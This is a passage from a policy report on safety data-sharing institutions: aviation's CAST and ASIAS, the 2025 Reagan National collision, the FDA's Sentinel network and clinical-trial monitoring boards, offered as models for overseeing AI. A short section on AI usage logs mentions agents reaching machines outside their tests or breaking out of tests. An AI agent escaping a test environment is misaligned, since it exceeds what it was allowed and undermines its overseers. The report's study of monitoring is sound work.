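But luck cannot explain most of the fall, because the risk stayed low. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents over those 23 years, adding up to 13.9 full airplane equivalents. That is about 0.6 a year, compared with 3.1 a year from 1987 to 2000. Even if loss of control and controlled flight into terrain had caused all of the later risk, the fall in risk from these two types would still account for about three-quarters of the total fall. The team concentrated on both, so it probably deserves a substantial part of the credit, though nobody can say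 how much.

### Why the team needed more than accident reports

As crashes became rarer, CAST had fewer to study. In August 2006 a Comair regional jet crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, after its crew chose the wrong runway for takeoff. It was the first fatal accident of this kind in 20 years. FAA analysts then searched 5.4 million records, most of them in government databases and NASA's collection of confidential reports, and found 116 earlier wrong-runway events.

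Jay Pardee, a senior FAA safety official, told AeroSafety World (*Preventive Fusion (Expanded Version)*, 2008) that probably no single airline's database would have revealed more than one of them. This is a strong argument for pooling, but the FAA could already search most of the 5.4 million records before the crash and did not know what to look for.

CAST created ASIAS to make such searches routine. The FAA and the industry launched it in October 2007 with "only a few carriers, manufacturers, and government and labor representatives" (FAA, *Report on Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing*, 2020).

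### What happens to an airline's data

Suppose a crew descending toward a mountain airport gets an alarm that they are too close to the ground, but they can see that they are not. The airline may then have flight recorder data showing the aircraft's height, speed and rate of descent, and a voluntary report in which the pilots explain what they saw and did. Unlike a report to NASA, the pilots' report goes to the airline, under a program that protects employees from punishment by either the airline or the FAA.

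The airline removes details that identify the crew and the company, then submits the data to MITRE, a nonprofit that runs a research center for the FAA. MITRE neither regulates airlines nor competes with them. Its head of aviation safety analysis, Ed Walsh, recalled in a MITRE article that it still had to show members first that it could protect their data, keep them anonymous and produce useful analyses.

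Each airline still owns the data it submits, and other members cannot access it directly, according to ASIAS's *Mission*. An agreement between MITRE and each airline sets the terms for storing, using and sharing the data. Members may use the results only for safety and never to punish anyone. As originally set up, the program had an executive board of officials, airlines, manufacturers and unions that had to approve every analysis.

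MITRE's analysts combine, or "fuse", the airline's data with radar tracks, weather and air traffic procedures. The recorder shows when the alarm sounded, the pilots' report shows how they understood it, and the radar track shows where the controller had sent them. To match these records, the software needs the date and time of the flight, which could identify the crew. NASA helped solve this by encrypting the identifying details and keeping the links on a trusted third party's server. An analyst can then see the weather at the time of the alarm without seeing the flight number.

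In December 2007, the board ordered the first "directed study", an in-depth analysis of false terrain alarms. Flight recorders had shown clusters of unexplained alarms at several mountain airports. When analysts laid the alarms over radar tracks, they found that controllers were giving some crews sharp turns and steep descents, which made it hard to stay above the minimum altitude for the area. At one airport, at least six arrivals dropped below that minimum on a single day. The type of alarm software on board also seemed to matter.

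An airline could have retrained its pilots, but it could not have redesigned the controllers' routes or the alarm. Ignoring the problem was also dangerous, because pilots who often hear false alarms may respond slowly to a real one. The analysts later used the study's findings to identify other airports with frequent alarms. According to MITRE, this and similar studies led to measures including new airspace procedures, redesigned avionics and additional pilot training.

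Members also receive benchmarks, so an airline can compare its rate of terrain alarms with the combined industry rate without learning any competitor's rate. After CAST introduces a remedy, the same kind of measurement can show whether the problem is becoming less common.

A suspected problem now goes through several groups before the industry acts on it. Airline staff may report it, or software may find a pattern in the data. A working group within ASIAS first evaluates the problem, then takes its findings to the US Safety Assurance Team, which decides whether to enter the problem in a national registry of safety issues and whether to study it further. CAST, or its counterpart for private aviation, can then assess the risk and develop measures. These measures are voluntary, so listing a problem in the registry does not guarantee that it will be fixed.

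### Where the data are kept

ASIAS began as a federated exchange in the stricter sense, in which members keep their own records. In the 2008 design that AeroSafety World described, the source data stayed physically at the airlines. Software there sent out only encrypted, de-identified summary statistics, such as how often a given type of event occurred, and MITRE archived the results of each analysis.

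By 2013, airlines were sending much more data to MITRE. *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), a review by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, describes airlines removing identities from their data and then transferring it to MITRE, which converted pilots' reports into a common vocabulary. MITRE could not have done this with summary statistics alone. ASIAS's *Overview* likewise describes MITRE as safeguarding the airlines' de-identified data, with the ability to query millions of flight records over a secure network.

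The airlines keep the identifiable originals, while MITRE holds de-identified copies that the airlines still own. A likely reason for the change is the need to combine data from different sources, since an analyst cannot match a radar track to a monthly average. The members' protection now depends less on where the data are stored and more on their agreements with MITRE and how well MITRE honors them.

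A MITRE paper, *Achieving Global Safety Data Aggregation and Processing* (Mwendwa, 2021), has since proposed a system closer to the original idea. It recommended "federated learning" for countries that will not send their flight data abroad. A central server would send a statistical model to each data owner, which would train it on its own records and return only the updates. Mwendwa suggested that this could have helped to reveal the Boeing 737 MAX's problems before its accidents, but nobody has tested that claim. Mwendwa also acknowledged that analysts who cannot see the raw records find it harder to check their quality or notice that one large member's data is outweighing the small members' data.

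### Gaps in the pool

The 2013 audit found that 44 airlines, which accounted for 95% of US airline operations, were contributing safety data. But ASIAS had flight-recorder data for only about 41% of operations, and none for some types of aircraft that made 100,000 to 360,000 flights a year. One airline captured only 60 to 75% of its monthly recordings because it had too few maintenance staff to download them. MITRE could see such gaps but could only ask the airline to fix them.

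By September 2020 the exchange had data from 41 airlines that accounted for 99% of operations, according to a follow-up audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021). The auditors also found that the FAA had no robust process for prioritizing requests for analysis. In 2013 the FAA had planned to add tools for predicting risks by 2018, but by the time of the audit it expected to finish integrating them in 2025.

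The FAA does not let the inspectors who oversee airlines use the confidential data. In the 2013 audit, 216 of the 292 inspectors and analysts who knew about ASIAS said access to national trends in those data would improve their oversight. The FAA had promised in 2009 to give trend data to the staff who write guidance for inspectors, but by 2021 inspectors still had no access to national trends.

The FAA could probably have shared national trends without losing the airlines' trust, because trends that don't identify individual airlines would be hard to use against any one airline. An AI exchange would face the same decision about what a regulator may see, and that decision would be easier to settle before the first company joins.

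### The collision near Reagan National Airport

Just before the January 2025 collision, which killed 67 people, the Army helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River on Helicopter Route 4 while the PSA Airlines jet was circling to land on runway 33. A helicopter over the river's east bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an airplane on a normal approach to that runway. The Army helicopter was farther from the bank and higher, and it hit the jet at about 278 feet.

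Several sources besides the reports to NASA had recorded close encounters near the airport. Homendy presented the evidence in testimony that included the full analysis from the NTSB's final report.

| Source | What it counted | Average | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | About 18 a year, 2020–2024 | PSA reviewed reports from its own pilots |
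| Ground receivers that pick up cockpit collision alarms | Instructions to a crew to climb or descend, within 10 nautical miles of the airport | About 15 a month, 2023–2025 | Available to ASIAS, which did not actively monitor them |
| The FAA's automated risk-detection system | An airplane and a helicopter within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month, 2021–2024 | Available to ASIAS, which did not actively monitor it |
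| FAA radar tracks | An airplane within 500 feet of a helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | 5.6 a month, 2018–2025 | The FAA did not use them to track close encounters |

The averages differ so much partly because the sources count different things. The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close", so nobody could easily compare airports or years. The NTSB recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition and publish a database of the encounters that meet it.

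### What the Army and the airline did not know

The Defense Department belonged to CAST, but the Army did not take part in ASIAS. The Army also did not ask the FAA for data or collect flight data from its own helicopters, which often flew above the route's maximum altitude. The NTSB concluded that the Army would probably have noticed this if it had monitored such data.

Army pilots were not reporting close calls either. In the year before the collision, pilots in the helicopter's brigade filed no hazard reports. Investigators found little fear of punishment among them, so a promise of immunity like the one for airline pilots would probably not have been enough to get them to report. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety.

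Helicopter crews often did not know they had been in a close encounter, because the alarm sounds in the airliner and a helicopter without the same equipment gets no warning. When one helicopter operator learned that its aircraft had been setting off alarms, it changed its procedures. PSA belonged to ASIAS but could not see the FAA's radar or risk-detection data, and it often reviewed alarms months after the event.

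Better sharing might therefore have changed how the Army flew. The NTSB asked the FAA to notify everyone involved in a close encounter while the data are still fresh. It also asked the Army to monitor its helicopters' flight data and to find out why its pilots do not use the reporting systems. The full list of recommendations is in the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*.

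### What the FAA had but did not analyze

The FAA's air traffic organization had at least some access to every source in the table, so the Army's absence does not explain why the FAA missed the danger. Its automated system produced 874 preliminary reports for the area around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, even though pilots and controllers were reporting close calls during the same period. The reviewers mostly checked whether people had followed the rules and did not normally search the voluntary reports.

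ASIAS had been set up to catch this kind of warning, and it had access to two of the most useful sources. Its analysts could have compared the number of encounters at each airport, but someone would have had to choose to look at that question. CAST's usual way of setting priorities would not have led them to do so. The team's chart of fatality risk for 2000 to 2022 has 14 categories of accident, none of which is midair collision. A ranking based on past deaths gives no weight to a hazard that killed nobody in the period, however many near misses there were.

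CAST had tried to allow for this. By 2007 it had a team working on remaining risks, including midair collisions, and ASIAS was supposed to identify new ones. After the 2025 collision, the FAA used several kinds of proximity data to look for similar conflicts around the country, and it could have run much the same analysis earlier.

### Warnings that managers did not act on

Controllers in the airport's tower had identified the problem years before. In 2013 an airliner and a military helicopter nearly collided in the same area as the later accident. The controllers formed a working group, which proposed moving or eliminating the part of Route 4 next to the airport. They repeated the proposal in later years. Members told investigators that senior managers had not told them why the FAA did not adopt it.

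The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart so that pilots would take extra care there. The FAA refused because the term referred to movements on the ground and the chart's specifications did not include it. The FAA's rules required annual reviews of the helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce records of any.

The FAA also did not act on a proposal to reduce the number of arrivals. Regional controllers submitted it in May 2023, but it never reached the right managers, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026).

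The failure to act probably did the most harm of the three. The controllers did not need pooled data to see that the route was too close to the runway, and moving it would have removed the conflict even if the Army had never shared a record. The NTSB made the FAA's inaction part of the probable cause, but listed the lack of effective data sharing and analysis among organizations as a contributing factor. The FAA removed that part of Route 4 from its charts about six weeks after the collision.

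The tower's working group was informal and had no written mission. Its members had the expertise to find a remedy, but none of them could commit the FAA to it or make a senior manager explain a refusal. CAST avoids this problem by requiring members to send officials with that authority and by tracking what they do afterward.

The NTSB recommended an independent review of the safety culture in the FAA's air traffic organization and a public audit of how air traffic facilities manage safety and share data with outside parties. The FAA does not have to follow these recommendations, and none of the 50 the board issued sets a deadline for managers to answer a proposal like the controllers'.

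## The US drug-safety network that leaves records where they are

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, studies side effects through the Sentinel System, a network of insurers and health systems that keep patients' records on their own computers. When the FDA has a question, each member runs the same program on its own records and sends back totals. ASIAS originally worked much like this, before airlines began sending copies of their data to MITRE. Sentinel still does most of its work this way and is probably the most complete working example of a federated exchange in the strict sense.

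### From mandate to network

Clinical trials are often too small, and their patients too carefully selected, to reveal a rare side effect before a drug goes on sale. To find such effects afterward, the FDA has long depended on reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers. Like pilots' reports to NASA, these miss events and provide no total from which to calculate a rate, according to *Developing a Standardized and Reusable Method to Link Distributed Health Plan Databases*.

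In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to build a system to actively look for risks. The law required access to data on 25 million people by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012, according to the Sentinel Coordinating Center (2016). The FDA funded a pilot, Mini-Sentinel, in 2009. The pilot came to include 18 large healthcare organizations with more than 350 million person-years of records (a person-year is one person observed for one year), according to HealthExec's *FDA pilot program surveys EHR, claims data to monitor drug safety*. The full system opened in February 2016, according to the FDA.

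The FDA chose to run Sentinel through contracts instead of writing formal rules, so it had to persuade insurers to take part. *Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons* describes how the FDA's team persuaded them by letting them help design the system. The resulting design left data holders in almost complete control of their records, but the FDA insisted that they translate the records into a common format.

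The data partners include Aetna and other large insurers, health systems, and the public insurance programs Medicare (mainly for people over 65) and Medicaid (for people on low incomes). The Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute leads the Sentinel Operations Center, which coordinates the partners' work, according to the Sentinel Initiative. The center is the trusted intermediary, as MITRE is for the airlines, but it normally receives much less of its members' data than MITRE does.

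### The path of a safety question

Suppose the FDA receives several reports of internal bleeding in people who take a new arthritis drug. Its staff must first turn this concern into a query that a computer can run. They choose an older drug for comparison, list the diagnosis codes that count as a bleed, and decide how long to follow each patient after the first prescription.

The Operations Center then writes these choices into a program, mostly from standard modules, and sends it to the partners. Each partner runs the program behind its own firewall and returns results that do not identify patients. The center combines the results and reports to the FDA, which has no direct access to the records, according to the FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access*. On May 22, 2025, the center sent 13 partners one such request, for information about people who had started taking any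 of 26 recently approved drugs, according to the Sentinel Initiative.

The same program can run at every partner because each keeps a copy of its data in the same layout, the Sentinel Common Data Model. The model has tables for dispensed drugs, diagnoses, medical procedures and the dates when each person was enrolled in the insurance plan. If an enrolled patient has no record of a hospital stay for bleeding, analysts can reasonably assume she had none. After she leaves the plan, a stay could go unrecorded, so the program stops counting her time. The enrollment dates thus give Sentinel a denominator for calculating rates, which voluntary reports lack.

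The partners convert the data themselves, so one partner's mistake could distort a combined result. Before new data go into a study, each partner runs a program that checks more than 900 parameters and lists errors for the partner to review. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describes these checks and how the data model gradually grew. In 2018, for example, the center added a table that links mothers to their infants so that the FDA could study drugs taken during pregnancy.

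### What the totals can show

Say that two partners return these invented results for the arthritis drug:

| | Bleeds on the drug | Person-years on the drug | Bleeds on the comparator | Person-years on the comparator | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner A | 12 | 40,000 | 6 | 40,000 | 2.0 |
| Partner B | 5 | 10,000 | 4 | 20,000 | 2.5 |

The simplest way to combine them is to add up the columns, which gives 17 bleeds in 50,000 person-years on the drug and 10 in 60,000 on the comparator, a ratio of 2.04. This makes the drug look a little safer than it is, because partner B's patients bleed more often whichever drug they take, and B supplies a third of the comparator's person-years but only a fifth of the drug's.

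The Mantel-Haenszel method avoids this problem by comparing the drugs within each partner first and then combining the comparisons:

rate ratio = sum of (drug bleeds × comparator person-years ÷ all person-years) ÷ sum of (comparator bleeds × drug person-years ÷ all person-years)

For partner A, the top term is 12 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000 = 6, and the bottom term is 6 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000 = 3. For partner B, the terms are 5 × 20,000 ÷ 30,000 = 3.33 and 4 × 10,000 ÷ 30,000 = 1.33. The combined ratio is 9.33 ÷ 4.33, or about 2.15, so patients bled roughly twice as often on the new drug.

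With only 27 bleeds, this could still be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.98 to 4.7, so the data are just compatible with no difference between the drugs. If more partners gave the network five times as many records with the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 1.5 to 3.1, and the FDA would have good evidence of a difference.

For this calculation, each partner sent out four numbers and kept its patients' names, dates, prescriptions and diagnoses on site. A very small count can still identify a particular patient, but cryptographic methods can add up the counts without revealing any one partner's figure.

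Real studies must also adjust for differences between the patients who take each drug. If doctors give the new drug mainly to older people, it will seem to cause more bleeding than it does. The partners can return separate counts for each age group, and the center can handle each group as it handled A and B above. To adjust for many characteristics at once, the program can estimate how likely each patient was to receive each drug, given their medical history, and weight the patients so that the two groups resemble each other.

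Under the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*, partners share results "typically in summary form", but some questions need more than totals. If a pattern looks suspicious, the FDA can use a separate program to examine individual patients' medical visits and prescriptions. Sentinel ran 11 such analyses from 2022 to 2024.

### A study of three blood thinners

People with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, often take blood thinners to prevent strokes, but these drugs can cause dangerous bleeding. No randomized trial had compared the newer blood thinners with one another for these patients. An earlier study of Medicare records had found that rivaroxaban, one of the newer drugs, had a worse balance of benefit and harm in patients aged 65 or older. Few studies had included many people under 65.

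*Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants* (Bradley, Simon and colleagues, 2026) used Sentinel to compare three of the drugs in patients aged 21 to 64. Four national insurers and one state's Medicaid program ran the analyses. The analyses included people who started a standard dose between October 2010 and February 2022, had been insured for at least the previous six months and had not taken another blood thinner during that time. They followed each patient until a stroke or bleed, a change of drug, or the end of treatment or insurance. Weighting made the groups similar in age, illnesses and other medicines.

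Rivaroxaban users had 10.0 stomach or intestinal bleeds per 1,000 person-years, compared with 5.4 for users of apixaban, the most common of the three drugs. The risk was 1.92 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 2.39). Strokes were about equally common with the two drugs. Users of the third drug, dabigatran, had strokes 1.74 times as often as apixaban users (1.13 to 2.68). The earlier study found no clear difference of this kind in older patients.

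The comparison of rivaroxaban and apixaban covered about 154,000 people but only 365 stomach or intestinal bleeds. Half of the patients were followed for 62 days or less. A single insurer might well have had too few events to tell the drugs apart, and it would have been even less likely to notice the difference in strokes, since the dabigatran users had only 38.

The study was observational, so patients taking each drug may have differed in ways the records did not show. Doctors may have preferred apixaban for patients who seemed likely to bleed, in which case the real gap between the drugs is wider than the measured one. Insurers' records also omit aspirin bought without a prescription, and commercial insurers do not reliably record deaths.

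Sentinel's standard modules also limited researchers to comparing two drugs at a time, whereas the Medicare study had analyzed all its drugs together. Bradley and colleagues therefore repeated that study with the two-at-a-time method, using the records of Sentinel's Medicare partner, and got much the same results. Researchers on a network are largely limited to what its shared tools can do, unlike those who hold all the records and can change their method when they like.

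### What the network has delivered

In April 2024, Sentinel's partners were gathering new data on 128.7 million people. The figure has since risen to about 138.7 million, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*. Including older records, the databases contain 371 million patient identifiers. That is more than the population of the United States, presumably because people who change insurers get a new identifier that nobody can match to the old one.

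The FDA worked on 86 studies through Sentinel from 2022 to 2024. According to the Sentinel Operations Center, the studies contributed to four drug label changes, one product withdrawal and five reviews of applications to sell a drug. In 17 studies, the FDA concluded that it did not need to act. The center prepared this assessment with the FDA, and "contributed" is a loose term, so readers can't tell how many decisions would have been different without Sentinel.

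Two of the cases show how the FDA uses the results. One began with a published report of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously during treatment with a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug. The FDA used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers and how often their blood sugar dropped. It combined the answer with other evidence, including poison center data, and approved a warning for the whole class.

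In the other case, the FDA removed a rule. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, can destroy white blood cells, and since 2015 a mandatory program had required doctors and pharmacies to document patients' blood tests. Sentinel's data showed how many patients were getting the tests and how often their white cells fell. After reviewing this and other evidence, an advisory committee voted 14 to 1 that the documentation was unnecessary for safe use, and the FDA ended the program in June 2025.

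Sentinel's record so far comes almost entirely from answering specific questions, and it has been less successful at finding dangers that nobody suspected. Since 2022 the FDA has regularly used software that compares users of a drug with other patients, or with themselves at other times, across many possible diagnoses at once. Most of the alerts have matched side effects known from clinical trials. Two led to a formal inquiry, and the FDA closed both at the first stage. These searches are fairly new, and there may have been no unsuspected dangers to find.

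The assessment does not include the network's cost, so it cannot show whether these results were worth the money. The FDA funds the Operations Center through a federal contract. It has also promised to maintain Sentinel as part of its agreement with the drug industry on the fees companies pay for drug reviews. The current agreement runs through fiscal year 2027.

### The questions it could not answer

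The FDA can order a manufacturer to study a possible danger after a drug goes on sale. By law, it must first decide whether its existing reports and Sentinel could answer the question instead. If they can't, the FDA records why, and these explanations show the network's limits.

Maro, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Six Years of the US Food and Drug Administration's Postmarket Active Risk*, reviewed the FDA's decisions about Sentinel from 2016 to 2021. The FDA used Sentinel to evaluate 133 safety concerns and found it insufficient for another 197, about 60% of the total. The FDA made many of these decisions while approving a drug and considering whether to order a study, so the sample probably contains more hard questions than usual. From 2022 to 2024, the FDA found Sentinel insufficient for another 134 concerns.

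Sentinel works best for events such as blood clots, which insurance records identify reliably. It did worst on harm to a fetus, followed by cancer and death. Cancer may take years to appear, and by then the patient may have changed insurers.

The Operations Center lists the causes for 2022 to 2024, leaving out concerns about pregnancy. One concern can have several causes:

- 60 needed clinical data that insurance claims do not contain, such as laboratory results;
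- 43 involved conditions that the standard medical codes could not identify well enough;
- 25 lacked a set of codes that researchers had checked against patients' charts or a similar standard;
- 25 needed information from doctors' notes;
- 25 needed a longer period of observation;
- 3 involved too few patients.

Adding more insurers would have brought in more patients but solved very few of these problems, most of which arose because the partners' records lacked the right information.

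Even a well-tested definition may not be good enough. Researchers had used a set of codes to identify patients with a rare brain infection, and about 90% of those patients had the disease. The FDA still judged Sentinel insufficient for eight concerns about this infection because it wanted a more precise definition or one developed in patients with multiple sclerosis, who were taking the drugs in question.

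The FDA has responded mainly by adding medical records from hospitals and clinics. A newer part of Sentinel links these records to insurance claims for more than 21 million people through two commercial suppliers, and for another 4.5 million through four academic institutions. The records contain test results and some doctors' notes, but they cover far fewer people than the claims do. The FDA chose partners that could share raw data with Sentinel's researchers, so this part is less strictly federated than the rest.

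The Innovation Center, which built the newer part, merged with the Operations Center in October 2024, and a third center, for public outreach, has closed. Before the merger, the FDA delayed its next round of contracts to absorb what it had learned, according to Citeline's *US FDA’s Sentinel System Strives To Stay Ahead Of Its Own Success*.

### What AI usage logs have and lack

An AI developer's logs can show which version of a model someone used, when, and for how long, whereas pharmacy records show only that a patient collected pills, not whether she took them. The developer also already has the denominators that Sentinel gets from insurance enrollment.

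The logs contain much less information about outcomes. An insurer receives a bill when a patient goes to the hospital, whatever the cause. A developer usually cannot see what happens to a user after the conversation ends, so it will not learn that bad medical advice put someone in the hospital. But the logs may record an agent's own actions, such as reaching a machine outside its test. A federated network for AI could therefore count what agents do much sooner than what happens to users.

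Insurance records also shared a vocabulary long before Sentinel existed, because hospitals have to code diagnoses in a standard way to get paid. AI developers have no such reason to describe failures in the same terms. For example, OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on troubled users are incompatible. Developers could use an AI model to label their logs, but someone would have to check the labels against human judgments at every company, as researchers check diagnosis codes against medical charts.

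Partners A and B both had patients on the same two drugs, so combining their results gave a better estimate of the difference between the drugs. But OpenAI and Anthropic each hold logs of their own models, so an average of their results would not describe either company's models. Combining results would still work for a comparison that each company can make internally, such as whether agents with internet access break out of tests more often than agents without it.

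The most serious difference may be that Sentinel's partners do not make the drugs. Aetna has little to lose if a blood thinner turns out to cause bleeding, so the FDA has little reason to suspect it of tampering with the count. An AI developer would run the query on its own product, and a high count could lead to lawsuits or new rules. Outsiders would therefore need a way to check that the program had run on complete logs. Cloud providers and large business customers are more like insurers, because many of them host or use several developers' models, though they see only part of what each model does.

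Sentinel also depends on the FDA, which pays for the work and whose public health powers allow the partners to run studies on de-identified records without asking each patient for consent. The agency uses the results to decide whether to change a drug's label or order a manufacturer to do a study. Developers could build a common data model for AI without such an agency, but they would need someone else to choose the questions, pay for the studies and act on the results.

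## Medical and biosafety advisory boards

Deciding whether to keep giving people a drug takes judgment as well as an accurate count of side effects. In a clinical trial, a data monitoring committee often makes that judgment first. Its members are outside experts who compare the treatment groups while the trial is still running. They advise the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) whether to continue, change or stop it. Normally only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports see the comparison.

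Advisers to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, proposed data monitoring committees for clinical trials in 1967. They reasoned that someone had to watch for harm as results came in, and that the people running a trial could not be fully objective about its results, according to the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). US regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one wherever patients risk death or serious harm. Its 2024 guidance was still a draft in July 2026, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026).

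### Members, charter and meetings

A committee typically has three to nine members, including doctors, one or two statisticians and an ethicist, according to the University of Washington course lectures *Interim Monitoring* (2023). The FDA suggests considering an ethicist for trials with unusually high risks or broad effects on public health.

The sponsor usually helps choose the members and pays them, so the rules on conflicts of interest have to be strict. Apart from that fee, a member should have no continuing financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. The FDA also considers people known to have strong views on the treatment unsuitable in most cases. But rigid rules would exclude many of the researchers who know the field best. *Data Monitoring Committees*, by CTTI, a group that works to improve clinical trials, treats some old ties as manageable,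 such as having served on a committee for the same company years earlier.

A written charter sets out the questions the committee will address, the data it will receive, the dates of its meetings and the recommendations it may make. Members should agree to it before the first analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrolls.

The committee's meetings have two parts. In the open session, the sponsor and the researchers can discuss recruitment, missing data and other matters that do not reveal which treatment is doing better. They leave before the closed session, in which an independent statistician presents the results for each group. Afterward the committee may tell the sponsor only that the trial should continue as designed. If it wants a change, it shares only the data the sponsor needs to decide, because knowing the early results could affect how the researchers run the rest of the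 trial.

The sponsor makes the final decision, though the University of Washington lecturers say, without giving a count, that it almost always accepts the committee's advice. A sponsor that rejects a safety warning must still investigate it, and must tell the FDA if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the harm. The committee normally reports to the sponsor, not to the regulator or the public.

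### Why the committee fixes its limits beforehand

A committee that keeps checking the data on a useless drug will eventually see what looks like a benefit. To judge whether a difference between two groups is more than chance, statisticians calculate a z-score, which is the difference divided by the variation they would expect from chance alone. If a drug has no effect, the z-score will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time, so researchers who analyze their data once commonly use 1.96 as their threshold.

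Each additional look at the data increases the probability of at least one false alarm. With two equally spaced looks, it rises to 8.3%, and with five it reaches 14.2%. Five independent looks would produce a higher probability, 22.6%, but here each look includes all the data from earlier ones. Lakens, in *Sequential Analysis*, gives 53% for 1,000 looks. A board that checked an AI system's failure rate every day would have the same problem.

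The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look. Two standard ways of doing so for five looks are:

| Look | Share of data collected | No adjustment | Pocock limits | O'Brien-Fleming limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 60% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 100% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |
| Overall false-alarm rate | | 14.2% | 5% | 5% |

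The O'Brien-Fleming limits follow a simple formula:

limit at look *i* = 4.56 ÷ √*i*

They make it very hard to stop the trial at the first look, when a few patients can change the result and staff may still be learning the procedures. By the last look the limit is close to the usual 1.96, so the trial needs few extra patients to compensate for the earlier looks. Pocock's constant limit makes early stopping easier but requires a larger trial, and Pocock himself later recommended against it.

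A trial of the drug AZT in the early 1990s shows how the limits work. Researchers in the United States and France planned to enroll 636 mothers and infants to test whether AZT would stop pregnant women from passing HIV to their babies. When they knew the HIV status of 363 infants, 13 in the AZT group had the virus, compared with 40 in the placebo group. The z-score was 4.03, while the O'Brien-Fleming limit for a five-look plan with 57% of the data in would be about 2.7, so chance was a very unlikely explanation. The monitoring board recommended stopping the trial early, and women in the placebo group could then get the drug.

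Committees cannot always meet just when a fifth of the data has arrived. Under a later method, they decide in advance how much of the 5% false-alarm rate they may use by each stage, then calculate the limit for the date they meet. That date must not depend on the results, because if a member asks for an extra meeting when the results look striking, the false-alarm rate can again rise above 5%.

Monitoring boards usually need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, since few people would want to keep exposing patients to a dangerous drug just to be certain about the danger. In 2002, the board overseeing a large American trial of combined hormone therapy for older women recommended stopping the trial after breast cancer cases crossed a limit the board had set beforehand. The board also weighed the therapy's other effects, because crossing a limit prompts a discussion about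 stopping but doesn't require the board to recommend it.

### The AstraZeneca announcement

On March 22, 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a trial with about 32,000 participants, mostly in the United States. The trial's monitoring board, which worked under NIH, had seen newer data that put the figure between 69% and 74%. The board wrote to AstraZeneca that the company had released the most favorable number instead of the most recent and complete one, and that such decisions "erode public trust in the scientific process" (Kahn, 2021, *AstraZeneca’s U.S. trial results debacle further widens its credibility gap*).

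Early the next morning the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH that had helped fund the trial, made the board's concern public. It said AstraZeneca might have used outdated information and urged the company to work with the board, according to CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data*. The letter soon leaked to newspapers. AstraZeneca replied that it had used a cut-off date of February 17, chosen in advance, and promised newer results within 48 hours.

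AstraZeneca's *AZD1222 US Phase III Primary Analysis Confirms Safety and Efficacy* (2021) reported 76% efficacy on March 25, after the company had presented the results to the board. The new figure was based on 190 cases of COVID-19, 49 more than the first, according to the University of Oxford (2021), which had developed the vaccine with the company. The journal article published that September gave 74%.

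AstraZeneca's argument about the cut-off had some merit, since choosing the date of an analysis beforehand is good statistical practice. But that did not oblige it to promote an old number when it had reason to expect a lower one. The difference was too small to change whether anyone should take the vaccine. Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, said on March 23, hours after the institute's statement, that the vaccine was probably very good. He also worried that the dispute would make people hesitate to take it.

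BloombergQuint reported that nobody had contacted AstraZeneca's executives about the concerns before the institute publicized them, and called the decision to publicize them unprecedented. Technology Networks' *An Unforced Error* reported that some experts blamed NIH for issuing such a brief statement. A charter could avoid much of this by setting a short deadline for the sponsor to correct a misleading claim and naming who will speak publicly if the sponsor misses it. *The Essential Role of Data and Safety Monitoring Boards* recommends that sponsors have a process for resolving disagreements with a board, though it focuses mainly on disagreements over how to run the trial.

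Even so, the company corrected its figure within three days. The board could challenge the figure because it had seen the newer data, and a public agency was willing to repeat the challenge. If a company had paid for the whole trial and appointed the board itself, the letter might have stayed private.

### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

A monitoring committee usually lasts as long as its trial, but NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) was set up as a permanent board. NIH created it in October 1974, after leading biologists had asked colleagues to postpone some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. The RAC helped NIH write safety guidelines, which came out in 1976.

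The NIH guidelines were not law, but an institution that accepted NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to follow them in all such work, including projects that others paid for, or risk losing its funding. Few universities could afford that, so NIH's advisory committee had a great deal of influence on laboratories despite having no legal power over them.

When researchers began transferring genes into patients, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) reviewed their plans in public meetings. Until 1997, the trials also needed approval from the NIH, which then left approval to the FDA. The RAC could still discuss a trial, but the trial could go ahead without its support.

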